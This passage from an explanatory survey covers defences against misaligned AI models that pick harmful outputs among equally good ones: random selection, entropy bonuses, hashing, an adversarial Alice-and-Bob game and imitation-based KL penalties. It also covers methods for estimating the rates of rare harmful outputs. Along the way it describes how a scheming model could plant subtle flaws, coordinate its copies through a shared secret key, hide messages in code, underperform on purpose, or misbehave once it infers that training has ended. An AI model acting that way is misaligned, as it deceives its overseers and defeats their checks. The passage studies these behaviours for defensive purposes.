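If K solutions share the top score and m of them are harmful, a misaligned model that chooses freely can pick a harmful one every time. If it had to choose uniformly at random, the probability of a harmful output would fall from 1 to m/K. With one harmful solution among 1,000, that probability would be 0.001.

A related approach is to sample every solution with a probability proportional to its reward, which is the aim of generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Equally good solutions then have equal probabilities, so the choice among them cannot carry hidden information. However, proportional sampling can greatly reduce the average reward. Suppose a task has 1,000 perfect programs with a reward of 1 and a million poor ones with a reward of 0.1. The poor programs together have 100 times the weight of the perfect ones, so the average reward is only about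 0.11. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the reward would return a perfect program about 91 per cent of the time and still give equally good programs equal probabilities.

The ratio m/K gives every program equal weight, while the base rate p weights each program by how often the model writes it, so the two can differ enormously. If each sound program has 99 flawed variants, each with the flaw in a different place, a uniform choice returns a flawed program 99 per cent of the time. A base distribution learned from people, who hardly ever write any of the variants, could return a flawed program one time in a million. Uniform sampling therefore improves on a model that always plants the flaw, but it may be much worse than imitating people.

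### Why entropy bonuses may fall short

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and developers can reward it directly. In maximum entropy reinforcement learning, training maximises the average reward plus α times the entropy of the model's outputs. The optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(R/α), where R is the output's reward, so outputs with equal rewards again have equal probabilities.

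Pfau and Irving expect two obstacles. Finding the optimal policy is probably intractable for most tasks, so developers can't rely on its properties. A model that falls short of the optimum can increase its entropy without becoming any safer, for example by varying the names of its variables.

If a program has 20 variables and eight suitable names for each, choosing the names uniformly at random gives 60 bits of entropy. The choice of whether to include the flaw adds at most one more bit. A model that randomises every name and always includes the flaw therefore reaches more than 98 per cent of the maximum entropy. An exact optimiser would include the flaw only half the time to gain the last bit, but ordinary training may never reach that optimum.

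Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether entropy bonuses protect against ordinary reward hacking. They trained Pythia language models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise posts, and used another language model to compare the results with reference summaries. With the smaller model, well-behaved runs under a KL penalty won 50 to 55 per cent of comparisons, compared with 30 to 35 per cent for the model before reinforcement learning.

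At the learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, the smaller model exploited the reward model's errors whatever the size of the entropy bonus. A learning rate ten times lower gave a win rate of about 50 per cent, but so did training with no bonus. The larger model did worse than its starting point in every entropy run, even at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one that worked with a KL penalty. Entropy tended to rise in the failed runs and to fall or stay stable in the good ones.

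This result agrees with the second obstacle, since entropy rose while quality fell. But it is indirect evidence about planted flaws, because the models had no hidden objective and the bonus was divided by the length of the output. The KL penalty also needed careful tuning, because small changes to its strength could cause the same failure.

### Why a random hash does not solve it

Theoretical computer scientists have another way to force a random choice. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The developers pick a random hash function with k output bits and accept a program only if all k bits are zero, so about one program in 2^k qualifies. For each request, they can raise k until the reward starts to fall. At that point hardly any good programs still qualify, which means there were roughly 2^k of them to begin with.

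If a request has about a million equally good programs, k = 20 leaves about one of them. Whether that program is flawed then depends on the hash, not on the model's choice. But finding it takes about a million attempts, and each extra bit of k doubles that number. A model can vary the spacing, comments and variable names over hundreds of lines, so Pfau and Irving think k might need to be in the thousands. With k = 1,000, the search would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts.

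A small k takes little compute but barely limits the model's choice. If the wording of a program offers 1,000 bits of choice, requiring 20 zero bits in the hash leaves about 980. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that a model could keep rewording its preferred solution until the hash fits, changing only the spacing and leaving the flaw in place.

The developers would have to hash only the choices that matter, such as the program's design or the packages it loads, so they would need to know which choices can do harm. A misaligned model might also perform badly on purpose when k is still small. The developers would then conclude that they had run out of good solutions and stop restricting the choice too early.

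### The game between Alice and Bob

Pfau and Irving propose training two AI models against each other, an idea they credit to David "Davidad" Dalrymple. Alice is the model that solves the task, and Bob tries to show that her solutions are predictable. When one wins, the other loses. Each round has four steps:

1. Bob sees the request and secretly chooses a classifier E, which labels every possible output as "evil" or not.
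2. Alice submits an output without seeing E.
3. If E does not label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If E does label it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce an output with a similar score that E accepts.

The last step prevents Bob from winning by labelling everything evil, because he has to show that Alice could have done about as well with an acceptable output. "Similar" must also include higher scores. Otherwise, Alice could win by submitting a program that scores so low that Bob has no acceptable program with a similar score.

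Suppose a request has ten equally good programs and one of them is flawed. If Alice always submits the flawed one, Bob can choose a classifier that accepts only one of the others, and he wins every time. If she submits some program only 5 per cent of the time, he can accept only that program and win 95 per cent of the time. Her best strategy is to submit each program with probability one tenth, so that she wins at least one round in ten whatever Bob does. Bob's best strategy is to accept a single program chosen uniformly at random, which holds her to the same rate.

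This pair of strategies is the game's Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Pfau and Irving sketch a proof for rewards of 0 or 1 and players with unlimited computing power. Alice has to spread her choices because she does not know which solutions Bob will reject. His classifiers therefore don't have to be related to actual harm, and the developers don't have to know her secret objective.

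To turn this into a safety guarantee, Pfau and Irving add a symmetric solutions assumption, that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar visible reward. This would hold if every bad program were a good program with a few subtle flaws that someone could remove without changing its score much. Since Alice chooses uniformly among the top-scoring outputs, they conclude that at least half of her outputs are good.

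The conclusion requires a slightly stronger assumption than the one Pfau and Irving state, namely that each bad output has its own good partner. If 99 flawed variants all sit near the same sound program, each has a good neighbour, but only one output in 100 is good. Pfau and Irving acknowledge that a fuller analysis would have to define "near".

### What the game could add to an entropy bonus

With unlimited computing power, the equilibrium is the same uniform distribution that an entropy bonus is meant to produce. Pfau and Irving consider this far from satisfactory, but they expect the game to work better when computing power is limited.

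They suggest letting Bob choose his classifier by writing a short prompt. A base language model calculates how likely Alice's output is with and without the prompt, and the classifier labels the output evil if the prompt makes it less likely. For example, Bob might write "use only standard libraries". If Alice always loads an obscure package to create a vulnerability, her programs become less likely under that prompt, and Bob can win with a program that doesn't use the package.

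No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of 20 variables, so the game would put little pressure on Alice to vary their names. Pfau and Irving argue that this could make training exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on tokens. The speed-up requires that short prompts, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the solution's length, can describe every property relevant to safety. The number of such prompts grows polynomially with the solution's length, while the number of possible solutions grows exponentially.

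This version of the game would miss any flaw that no short prompt can separate from sound code. Bob also introduces a new risk, because if he and Alice share a misaligned goal, he could avoid the classifiers that expose her, and training would never reveal that better ones existed.

### When one half is enough

A guarantee that half of all programs are good is useless against the record-wiping flaw, which does its damage in a single program, but much more useful against harms that require harmful choices in many programs. If an attack needs a harmful choice in each of 20 separate programs, and each choice is independently harmful half the time, the attack succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. This probability would meet the owners' target of 10⁻⁸ only if the attack needed at least 27 such choices.

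An attack that tolerates some failures is much more likely to succeed, as the table shows.

| Harmful choices that the attack needs | Probability if each choice is harmful half the time | Probability if each choice is harmful one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All 20 of 20 | 0.000001 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| At least 15 of 20 | 0.02 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| At least 12 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.00000006 |
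| Any one of 20 | 0.999999 | 0.88 |

Pfau and Irving mainly address such objectives, which a model pursues across many requests while no single output does unacceptable harm. They note that MONA addresses an overlapping problem. MONA is a training method that prevents multi-step reward hacking by rewarding only short-term results, whereas their method relies on randomness.

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, which choosing at random on each request does not guarantee. Suppose copies of Alice share a secret key and use it to turn the date into what looks like a coin toss. They all make the harmful choice on heads and the harmless one on tails. Each output looks like a random choice to a Bob without the key, but all 20 choices are harmful on half of all days. An all-powerful Bob could work out the pattern from the request, but a real one might not.

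### Could the game make a good model worse?

In the comments on the proposal, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the game may reward harm. If the developers give Bob only safety-relevant classifiers and Alice always writes sound programs, Bob's best move is to flip a classifier so that it labels sound programs evil. He then wins by producing a flawed program with the same score.

If Bob has only two classifiers, one that rejects flawed programs and one that rejects sound ones, Alice's best strategy is to write flawed programs half the time. Training would then raise a model's risk from 10⁻⁶ to one half. Greenblatt sees no way to turn a game that encourages harm half the time into one that almost never does, and therefore considers the proposal "sunk".

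One of the authors replies that good solutions should greatly outnumber bad ones under ideal reward-proportional sampling, so a model that always behaves well would already be close to the equilibrium. Greenblatt points out that this relies on the ideal optimum, which the smaller set of classifiers was meant to avoid. The author agrees that a restricted set makes a significant difference, but expects Bob to prefer narrow classifiers to simple flipped ones. If Alice behaves well, most of the prompts that catch her out would concern structure, such as which paper a research proposal draws on, not safety. If she secretly pursues one objective, Bob would choose classifiers that reject the outputs serving it.

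The author then separates three goals for the game:

- Alice's outputs should cover nearly all the reasonable solutions.
- Alice should find it hard to serve the same hidden objective on many requests, even if every output serves some hidden objective.
- The total probability of serving any harmful objective should be low.

The author thinks the first two are achievable, because an output that satisfied many of Bob's classifiers at once would be hard to find, and one that served many harmful objectives at once would look bad. A high-stakes setting requires the third, which needs many more classifiers that exclude every harmful objective. The author doubts that prompts could do this for vulnerabilities in code. This largely concedes Greenblatt's point. For the coding system in the example, the game might prevent a long campaign of coordinated vulnerabilities, but it doesn't usefully limit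 the record-wiping flaw.

### Staying close to what people would write

Greenblatt prefers a KL penalty that keeps the model close to an imitation of people. People take over partway through the model's outputs and continue them as effectively and safely as they can. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and training penalises the first model for diverging from the second.

The exact optimum under a KL penalty gives equally rewarded outputs the same relative probabilities as the reference model. In the earlier case, where flawed programs always pass the tests and one in ten sound programs passes, the risk would be at most about 10⁻⁵ if the imitator's base rate of flawed programs is 10⁻⁶. An entropy bonus instead would make all passing programs equally likely, including flawed variants that people almost never write.

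The penalty is also high for harms that require many unusual choices. If a model hides a particular 60-bit message in every program, and the imitator would produce that message by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, the KL divergence is about 42 nats. A single rare flaw adds much less divergence, and a limit of 5.9 nats could still allow it in nearly half of all programs.

*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains why people have to continue text that an AI has started. Suppose a misaligned model learns from complete human answers and then writes its own. Halfway through, it may notice a mistake that a person would not have made. For example, it may fail to write a function of exactly 100 lines but easily see that it has failed. It can then infer that it is no longer in training and misbehave. If the training data also contain AI-written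 openings with human continuations, the model can no longer infer from a mistake in the opening that training is over.

The write-up's example has a billion tasks, of which people do 1 per cent. If each answer is a single token, the estimate is that the AI would fail on purpose at most about once in ten million tasks, because training would quickly remove the habit. For answers of up to ten words, the write-up describes training ten models in turn, one for each word. People would continue from whatever the earlier models had written, and the estimated failure rate is about one in 100,000.

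Longer answers would need too many models, so the practical version trains one model repeatedly on human continuations of perhaps 200 words. The write-up conjectures that this would bring the failure rate back to about one in ten million, and expects the human work to cost less than ten times as much as writing complete answers. When the imitator serves as the reference for a model trained by reinforcement learning, that model's text will look less human, so the continuations may have to be much shorter and the human work more expensive.

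None of these rates comes from an experiment. If the base rate were one in ten million, best-of-1,000 would have a risk of at most 0.0001. The argument also depends on the assumptions that the AI cannot tell training tasks from real ones and cannot cause a catastrophe in very few actions. The second assumption excludes the record-wiping flaw. According to the write-up, the method does not eliminate rare failures. Cohen and colleagues showed that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

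### Who would supply the demonstrations?

The author who replied to Greenblatt agrees that a KL penalty would be worth adding. The author first objected that it has the same weakness as an entropy bonus, since both work on individual tokens, but withdrew the objection after reading the write-up. Greenblatt does not favour a plain base model as the reference, because it might be misaligned or, if not, much less capable than people.

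The remaining disagreement is about whether training can rely on human demonstrators. Greenblatt's method needs people to keep writing new continuations throughout training, and the author expects this to become a problem once the AI is more capable than they are. Pfau and Irving are considering AI systems that do AI research at that level, and they do not want to assume that sufficiently capable demonstrators will be available. The author might be persuaded that Greenblatt's method is better if access to such people were cheap, but that would still depend on how many demonstrations the method needs and how quickly it can remove an existing bad habit, such as loading an insecure package in the first few lines.

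A system kept close to an imitator can still outperform it. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* found that, in chess and Go, search with a KL penalty towards a model of human play was stronger than the imitation model alone and predicted human moves more accurately. But people can check who won a game without understanding every move, and they have no such check for a subtle vulnerability in a research codebase.

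Greenblatt suggests combining the KL penalty with other measures that correlate with harmless outputs and leave the model fewer solutions to choose from. He guesses that much depends on how far training may stop short of the ideal result. He thinks developers would probably need some idea of which outputs are dangerous in order to approach a safe policy quickly enough. This suggests using a reference such as human imitation.

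### How to test a defence

UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists four open questions about unexploitable search and reports no known earlier work on them. One is how to design a protocol in which one team tries to break the defences that another team builds. Another is how to build a simple benchmark that shows when a search is exploitable. A third is whether GFlowNets, maximum entropy training, KL penalties or games that reward diversity can solve the problem. The fourth is how well a training loop would work with one model trying to defeat an inspector and another repeatedly repairing the inspector.

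UK AISI's theoretical questions include how to restrict the solutions in the ways that matter, even when a model may underperform to avoid the restriction. It also asks whether someone could prove that a system doesn't use its free parameters, and so picks arbitrarily among equally good options. Such a proof would remove the need to restrict the solutions, but it would have to cover the model's actual behaviour, including on requests where the model recognises an opportunity to use those parameters.

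In the comments on the proposal, one of its authors describes a test of the game. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it with the game. If the rate of vulnerable programs returned to normal, and the number of training steps grew only in proportion to the number of bad examples, the author would be fairly confident that the game was useful.

Such a test could find a normal rate and still miss the record-wiping flaw. Even if the game left the flaw in one program in 1,000, a sample of a few hundred programs would usually contain no example of it.

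## Measuring how rare the harmful outputs are

Any bound that multiplies the base rate p needs a value for p, and the simplest way to get one is to draw programs from the base model and check each for the flaw. The chance that n draws are all clean is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np reaches about 3. After n clean draws, developers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

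Certifying p = 10⁻⁶ this way takes three million clean draws. A model whose rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ would fail the test 95 per cent of the time, since three million draws contain three flawed programs on average. To pass about three times in four, a model needs a true rate of 10⁻⁷.

The owners' target of 10⁻⁸ per use requires far more draws. The bound M·p guarantees this target for best-of-1,000 only if p is at most 10⁻¹¹, which takes 300 billion clean draws to certify. The owners could instead test the programs that the search selects. They would need 300 million clean selected programs, each the best of 1,000 draws, so the model would still write 300 billion programs. But they would have to check only the selected ones, and the result would not depend on the worst-case bound. They would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the score or N.

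### Rarer than a random sample can show

Low probability estimation tries to measure such rates with far fewer samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem with a distribution of inputs D, a model M and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output. The task is to estimate efficiently

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

Their models always give the same output for the same input, so all the randomness is in the inputs. The coding model also makes random choices as it writes, but the definition still applies if the random numbers used to make those choices are counted as part of the input.

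To compare methods, Wu and Hilton needed cases where they could find the true probability. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The rare event was the model giving one particular token the highest probability of coming next. They wrote eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python, English words and Spanish text, and drew each token independently.

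The true rates were measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Up to 256 target tokens were then chosen in each case, with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

### Searching for inputs that trigger the event

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q, under which the event is more common than under the original distribution D, and then corrects for the change. An input x that triggers the event counts as D(x)/Q(x), and any other input counts as zero. The average of these values equals the true rate in expectation if Q gives some probability to every triggering input. With a well-chosen Q, the average converges after few samples.

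Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each position in the input separately:

1. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current distribution, starting with the original one.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, which is the model's score for that output.
3. Multiply each token's original probability by exp(s/T) and rescale. Here s is the token's estimated effect, averaged over the batches so far with more weight on recent ones, and T controls how strong the adjustment is.
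4. Compute the reweighted estimate for the batch, and start again with the new distribution.

The final answer is the average over 256 batches. ITGIS can miss events that depend on combinations of tokens, such as an output that appears only when the last two tokens match.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) accounts for combinations of tokens by weighting whole inputs, with Q(x) proportional to D(x)·exp(logit/T). Q can't be sampled directly, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects it so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to Q(x). It discards the first third of the walk and reweights the rest. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an attack that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training.

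Both methods return a positive estimate only if they find at least one input that triggers the event.

### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Activation extrapolation needs no such input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the event.

The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It treats this gap as normally distributed and uses that distribution to estimate the probability that the target has the highest logit.

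Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) collects 65,536 activation vectors from just before the model's last step and rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated. It finds the direction of the nearest point at which the model would output the target, then splits each vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and QLD estimates the target's probability as the share of these vectors that would produce it. Sorting the parts makes it possible to count these vectors without listing every pair.

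The pairing assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, and it helps only if both contribute to the event. If the event occurs when the sum of two independent, equally variable normal quantities exceeds a high limit, QLD needs roughly p^(−1/2) samples, or about 1,000 for p = 10⁻⁶. If the event depends on only one of the two quantities, QLD needs about a million samples, as ordinary sampling does.

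### How the four methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e of a true rate p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/e − ln(p/e) − 1. This loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, giving 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions; lower is better.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
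|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate about 4 times too low, or about 11 times too high, has a loss of 1.5, so even the best method was rough. Importance sampling beat extrapolation on average at every model size, and MHIS had the clearest lead on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because tokens interact more in larger models. QLD improved when they gave it many more samples, but it levelled off at a worse loss than the importance sampling methods, which suggests that its independence assumption is poor.

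The losses in the table also make the methods look better than they would in practice. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted using the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that developers would not have those rates, since they are what the methods are meant to estimate.

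Single-token events are much simpler than the record-wiping flaw. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that developers who feared one particular token could filter it out. The definition also allows more complicated events. For example, C could be another language model's answer when asked whether a program contains a bug. But nobody has run these four methods on such an event with a known rate of one in a million.

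### The case for methods that need no example

Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center, which continues to favour extrapolation even though extrapolation did worse in this comparison. One of their arguments uses a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits that looks random. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. We can still estimate the probability of that hash at about 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

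In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center applies the same idea to harm. Suppose a detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and researchers have found the internal feature for each. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are active is 10⁻⁴⁰. This calculation estimates the probability of a case too rare to find by sampling.

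Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of harmful outputs. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this means finding failures and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Training on an estimate that doesn't require examples of failure could reduce failures that no search can find.

However, assuming independence can greatly underestimate the risk. In the earlier ten-module example, each fragment of the attack appears in one draft in ten, so the risk is 10⁻¹⁰ if the fragments appear independently. If a single tendency of the model puts all ten fragments into the same systems, the risk is 0.1, a billion times higher.

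The Center describes a similar failure in its own approach, which models a network one layer at a time. In its example, a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes the function again and checks that the two answers agree. They always agree, but a method that discards information about how the first layer got its answer treats the two as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50 per cent chance of agreement.

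No efficient method can be accurate for every possible network, because the general problem is at least NP-hard. The Center hopes for something weaker, an estimate that uses all the information that went into training the model. If training produced a model that sometimes decides to do harm, that information should be enough to detect it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and others, studies basic layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. According to Parulekar and Liu, its algorithms track summary statistics through the layers and can outperform sampling, including on rare events. The result does not yet apply to the networks that matter for safety, because training gives them structure that random weights lack.

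### Breaking a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu estimate the same single-token probabilities with adaptive multilevel splitting, an older technique for simulating rare events. They give each activation vector a score, which is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The event occurs when this score reaches zero. The method works in stages:

1. Draw a population of activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones.
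2. Set a threshold that only some of them pass, and record the share that do.
3. Discard the rest, copy the survivors, and move the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the recorded shares of the population that survive each stage. If a tenth survives each of six stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁶, even though each stage involves only a one-in-ten event.

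Parulekar and Liu also introduce a family of losses that stay finite when an estimate is zero and so do not need the fitted curve. Each loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An adjustable parameter controls how much more the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates.

The best activation method depended on that setting. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. A developer who plans to multiply the estimate by 1,000 might prefer QLD for that reason, but QLD can still underestimate the probability of a particular event.

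Some of the splitting method's estimates were far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal strings. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the fitted distribution having the wrong tails. The method may also find activations that no text could produce. Even the true rates are uncertain for the rarest outputs, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

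Whether a model responds harmfully to a given request may depend on which answer it samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers at random for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

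To estimate these probabilities with less compute, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model. They subtract the model's average internal activations on safe examples from its average on unsafe ones, then add a multiple of the difference to its activations as it writes. They can also blend the two versions, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the answers closer to what the original would write. They search over these settings for the version they expect to give the steadiest estimates.

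They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, a request to the coding system might have only two possible flawed programs, A and B.

| Program | Probability under the original model | Probability under the unsafe version | Weight | Expected number in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
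| Flawed program A | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
| Flawed program B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 |
| Any sound program | nearly 1 | 0.5 | counts as 0 | 50 |

With the expected numbers, the estimate from a hundred draws is (10 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ + 40 × 5 × 10⁻⁷)/100 = 10⁻⁶, which is the correct rate. Direct sampling would need millions of draws for a comparable estimate.

Developers can also inspect the scores of the flawed programs in the sample. To estimate the risk after best-of-1,000, they can multiply each weight by 1,000·u^999, where u is the quantile of the program's score under the original model, and take the average. If A has a middling score and B ranks first, the risk is about 0.0002, a fifth of the worst case, M·p.

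The estimate will usually be too low if the original model produces a flaw much more often than the unsafe version does. Suppose there is also a flawed program C, with probability 10⁻⁵ under the original model and 10⁻⁹ under the unsafe version. The true rate is now eleven times as high, but a hundred draws will almost never contain C, so the estimate usually stays near 10⁻⁶ and nothing in the sample would warn the developers. The method is still correct on average because, when C does appear, its weight of 10,000 makes the estimate far too high.

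In experiments, Angell and colleagues' method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would miss such an event 95 per cent of the time. But they compared the method against estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful outputs. This comparison therefore cannot check the smallest estimates in their paper, which are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². The method also needs access to the model's internals.

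### Forecasting the riskiest of a million requests

A test set may contain no request as dangerous as the worst one in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues use the highest risks in the test set to forecast the risk of that worst request. Schwarzer and Niekum explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) that each test request gets a risk score, for example −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability of a harmful answer. The developers plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer requests.

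For example, suppose that among 999 test requests, the tenth-riskiest has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest has p = 10⁻⁶. The method takes 10⁻⁸ as the risk that one request in 100 exceeds, and 10⁻⁶ as the risk that one in 1,000 exceeds. ln(1/p) therefore falls by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8, as requests become ten times rarer. A straight line means that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity. A line through just these two points gives a forecast of about 0.00003 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 0.003 for the riskiest of a million. If the tenth-riskiest request had p = 10⁻⁷ instead, the forecast for a million requests would be about 0.0002, so the forecast is sensitive to small changes in the top scores.

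The forecast assumes that the test set contains the kinds of requests that turn out worst. If one request in 50,000 always produces a flawed program, 999 tests have only a 2 per cent chance of including one, while a million uses would include about 20. The forecast of 0.003 would then be far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts that a dataset marks as toxic, and scored each prompt by the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

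Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest risks are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the stand-in, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They apply each adjustment only where it would lower a task's risk score, so that the model is less likely to become predictable by becoming more dangerous.

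In an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training that simply minimised risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both lowered the worst risks by about the same amount. In a simulated grid with rare traps, the training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent to do its task better had a similar effect. The training also improved forecasts on the toxic prompts. It still depends on the risk score, so a harm that the score doesn't measure could remain as unpredictable as before.

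### What counts as a guarantee

None of these estimates is a bound. An importance sampling estimate is correct on average but can be far too low in any one run, and extrapolation depends on a fitted shape that nobody has checked in the region that matters. Parulekar and Liu describe their own estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified limits.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute bounds that hold with certainty for one prompt. They treat the model's possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. They count an answer as harmful once its opening is harmful, whatever follows. A search guided by the model's activations explores the branches that seem most likely to be harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total is a lower bound on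 the true probability of harm, however poor the guidance, and more searching can only raise it.

In one test, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed words. At the standard sampling temperature, a search that generated 1,000 tokens showed that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and an exact form of the 3/n calculation put the probability between 0 and 0.052.

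The search bound shows that this model would miss a target of 10⁻⁸ on that prompt. It cannot show that a model meets a target, although the paper presents its framework as safety certification. The same tree could give an upper limit on p by adding up the probabilities of the sound answers. But for p = 10⁻⁶, the search would have to cover all but a millionth of the model's probability, which is hopeless when there are so many ways to write a program.

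Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If each answer is independently unsafe with probability 10⁻⁶, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first 105,000 or so are all safe. The researchers train a second model to predict this number for each prompt, then correct its predictions using a limited number of answers sampled for separate prompts. The corrected prediction is a lower bound that holds for a chosen share of future cases, such as 90 per cent, minus an allowance for finite data. It holds even if the answers to a prompt depend on one another, but future prompts must come from the same distribution as those used for the correction.

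A 90 per cent guarantee across prompts does not bound a one-in-a-million risk, because the remaining 10 per cent could include prompts for which the first answer is always unsafe. Aiming for 99.9999 per cent does not help, because the theorem's correction is too large. Even if the developers sampled long enough to check every prediction, reducing the correction to one in a million at 95 per cent confidence would take about 2 × 10¹³ prompts.

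| Method | What it gives | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| n clean random draws | p is at most about 3/n | 95 per cent confidence, for the tested distribution |
| Tree search by Nazeri and colleagues | p is at least the total found | Certainty, for one prompt and one definition of harm |
| Calibrated limit by Davidov and colleagues | The first unsafe answer probably comes no earlier than a stated draw | A chosen share of cases, with a chosen confidence |
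| Importance sampling | An estimate of p | Correct on average if the sampling distribution covers every failure |
| Activation extrapolation and splitting | An estimate of p | The fitted distribution of activations |
| A line through the highest risks | A forecast of the worst request | A straight tail and a representative test set |

Only the first row gives the upper bound on p that M·p requires, and it is also the row that needs millions of samples.

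### When the requests change

Angell and colleagues measured how much the wording of a harmful request affects the probability of a harmful answer. They asked another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was about 9 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with one of the rewordings.

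If one request in a thousand shifts from the first kind to the second, the average risk rises to about 0.0002, roughly 200 times the measured rate. Developers can allow for limited shifts in requests with the same argument they use for outputs. If no request becomes more than R times as common as in the tests, p rises by at most a factor of R. But no useful R exists when an attacker has found a dangerous wording, because they can send it every time.

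Angell and colleagues could predict the worst risk among unseen requests by measuring a random 30 per cent of the rewordings and forecasting the rest. This is an easy test of generalisation if most requests had rewordings in both the measured and forecast groups, as the random split suggests.

### When the check misses the harm

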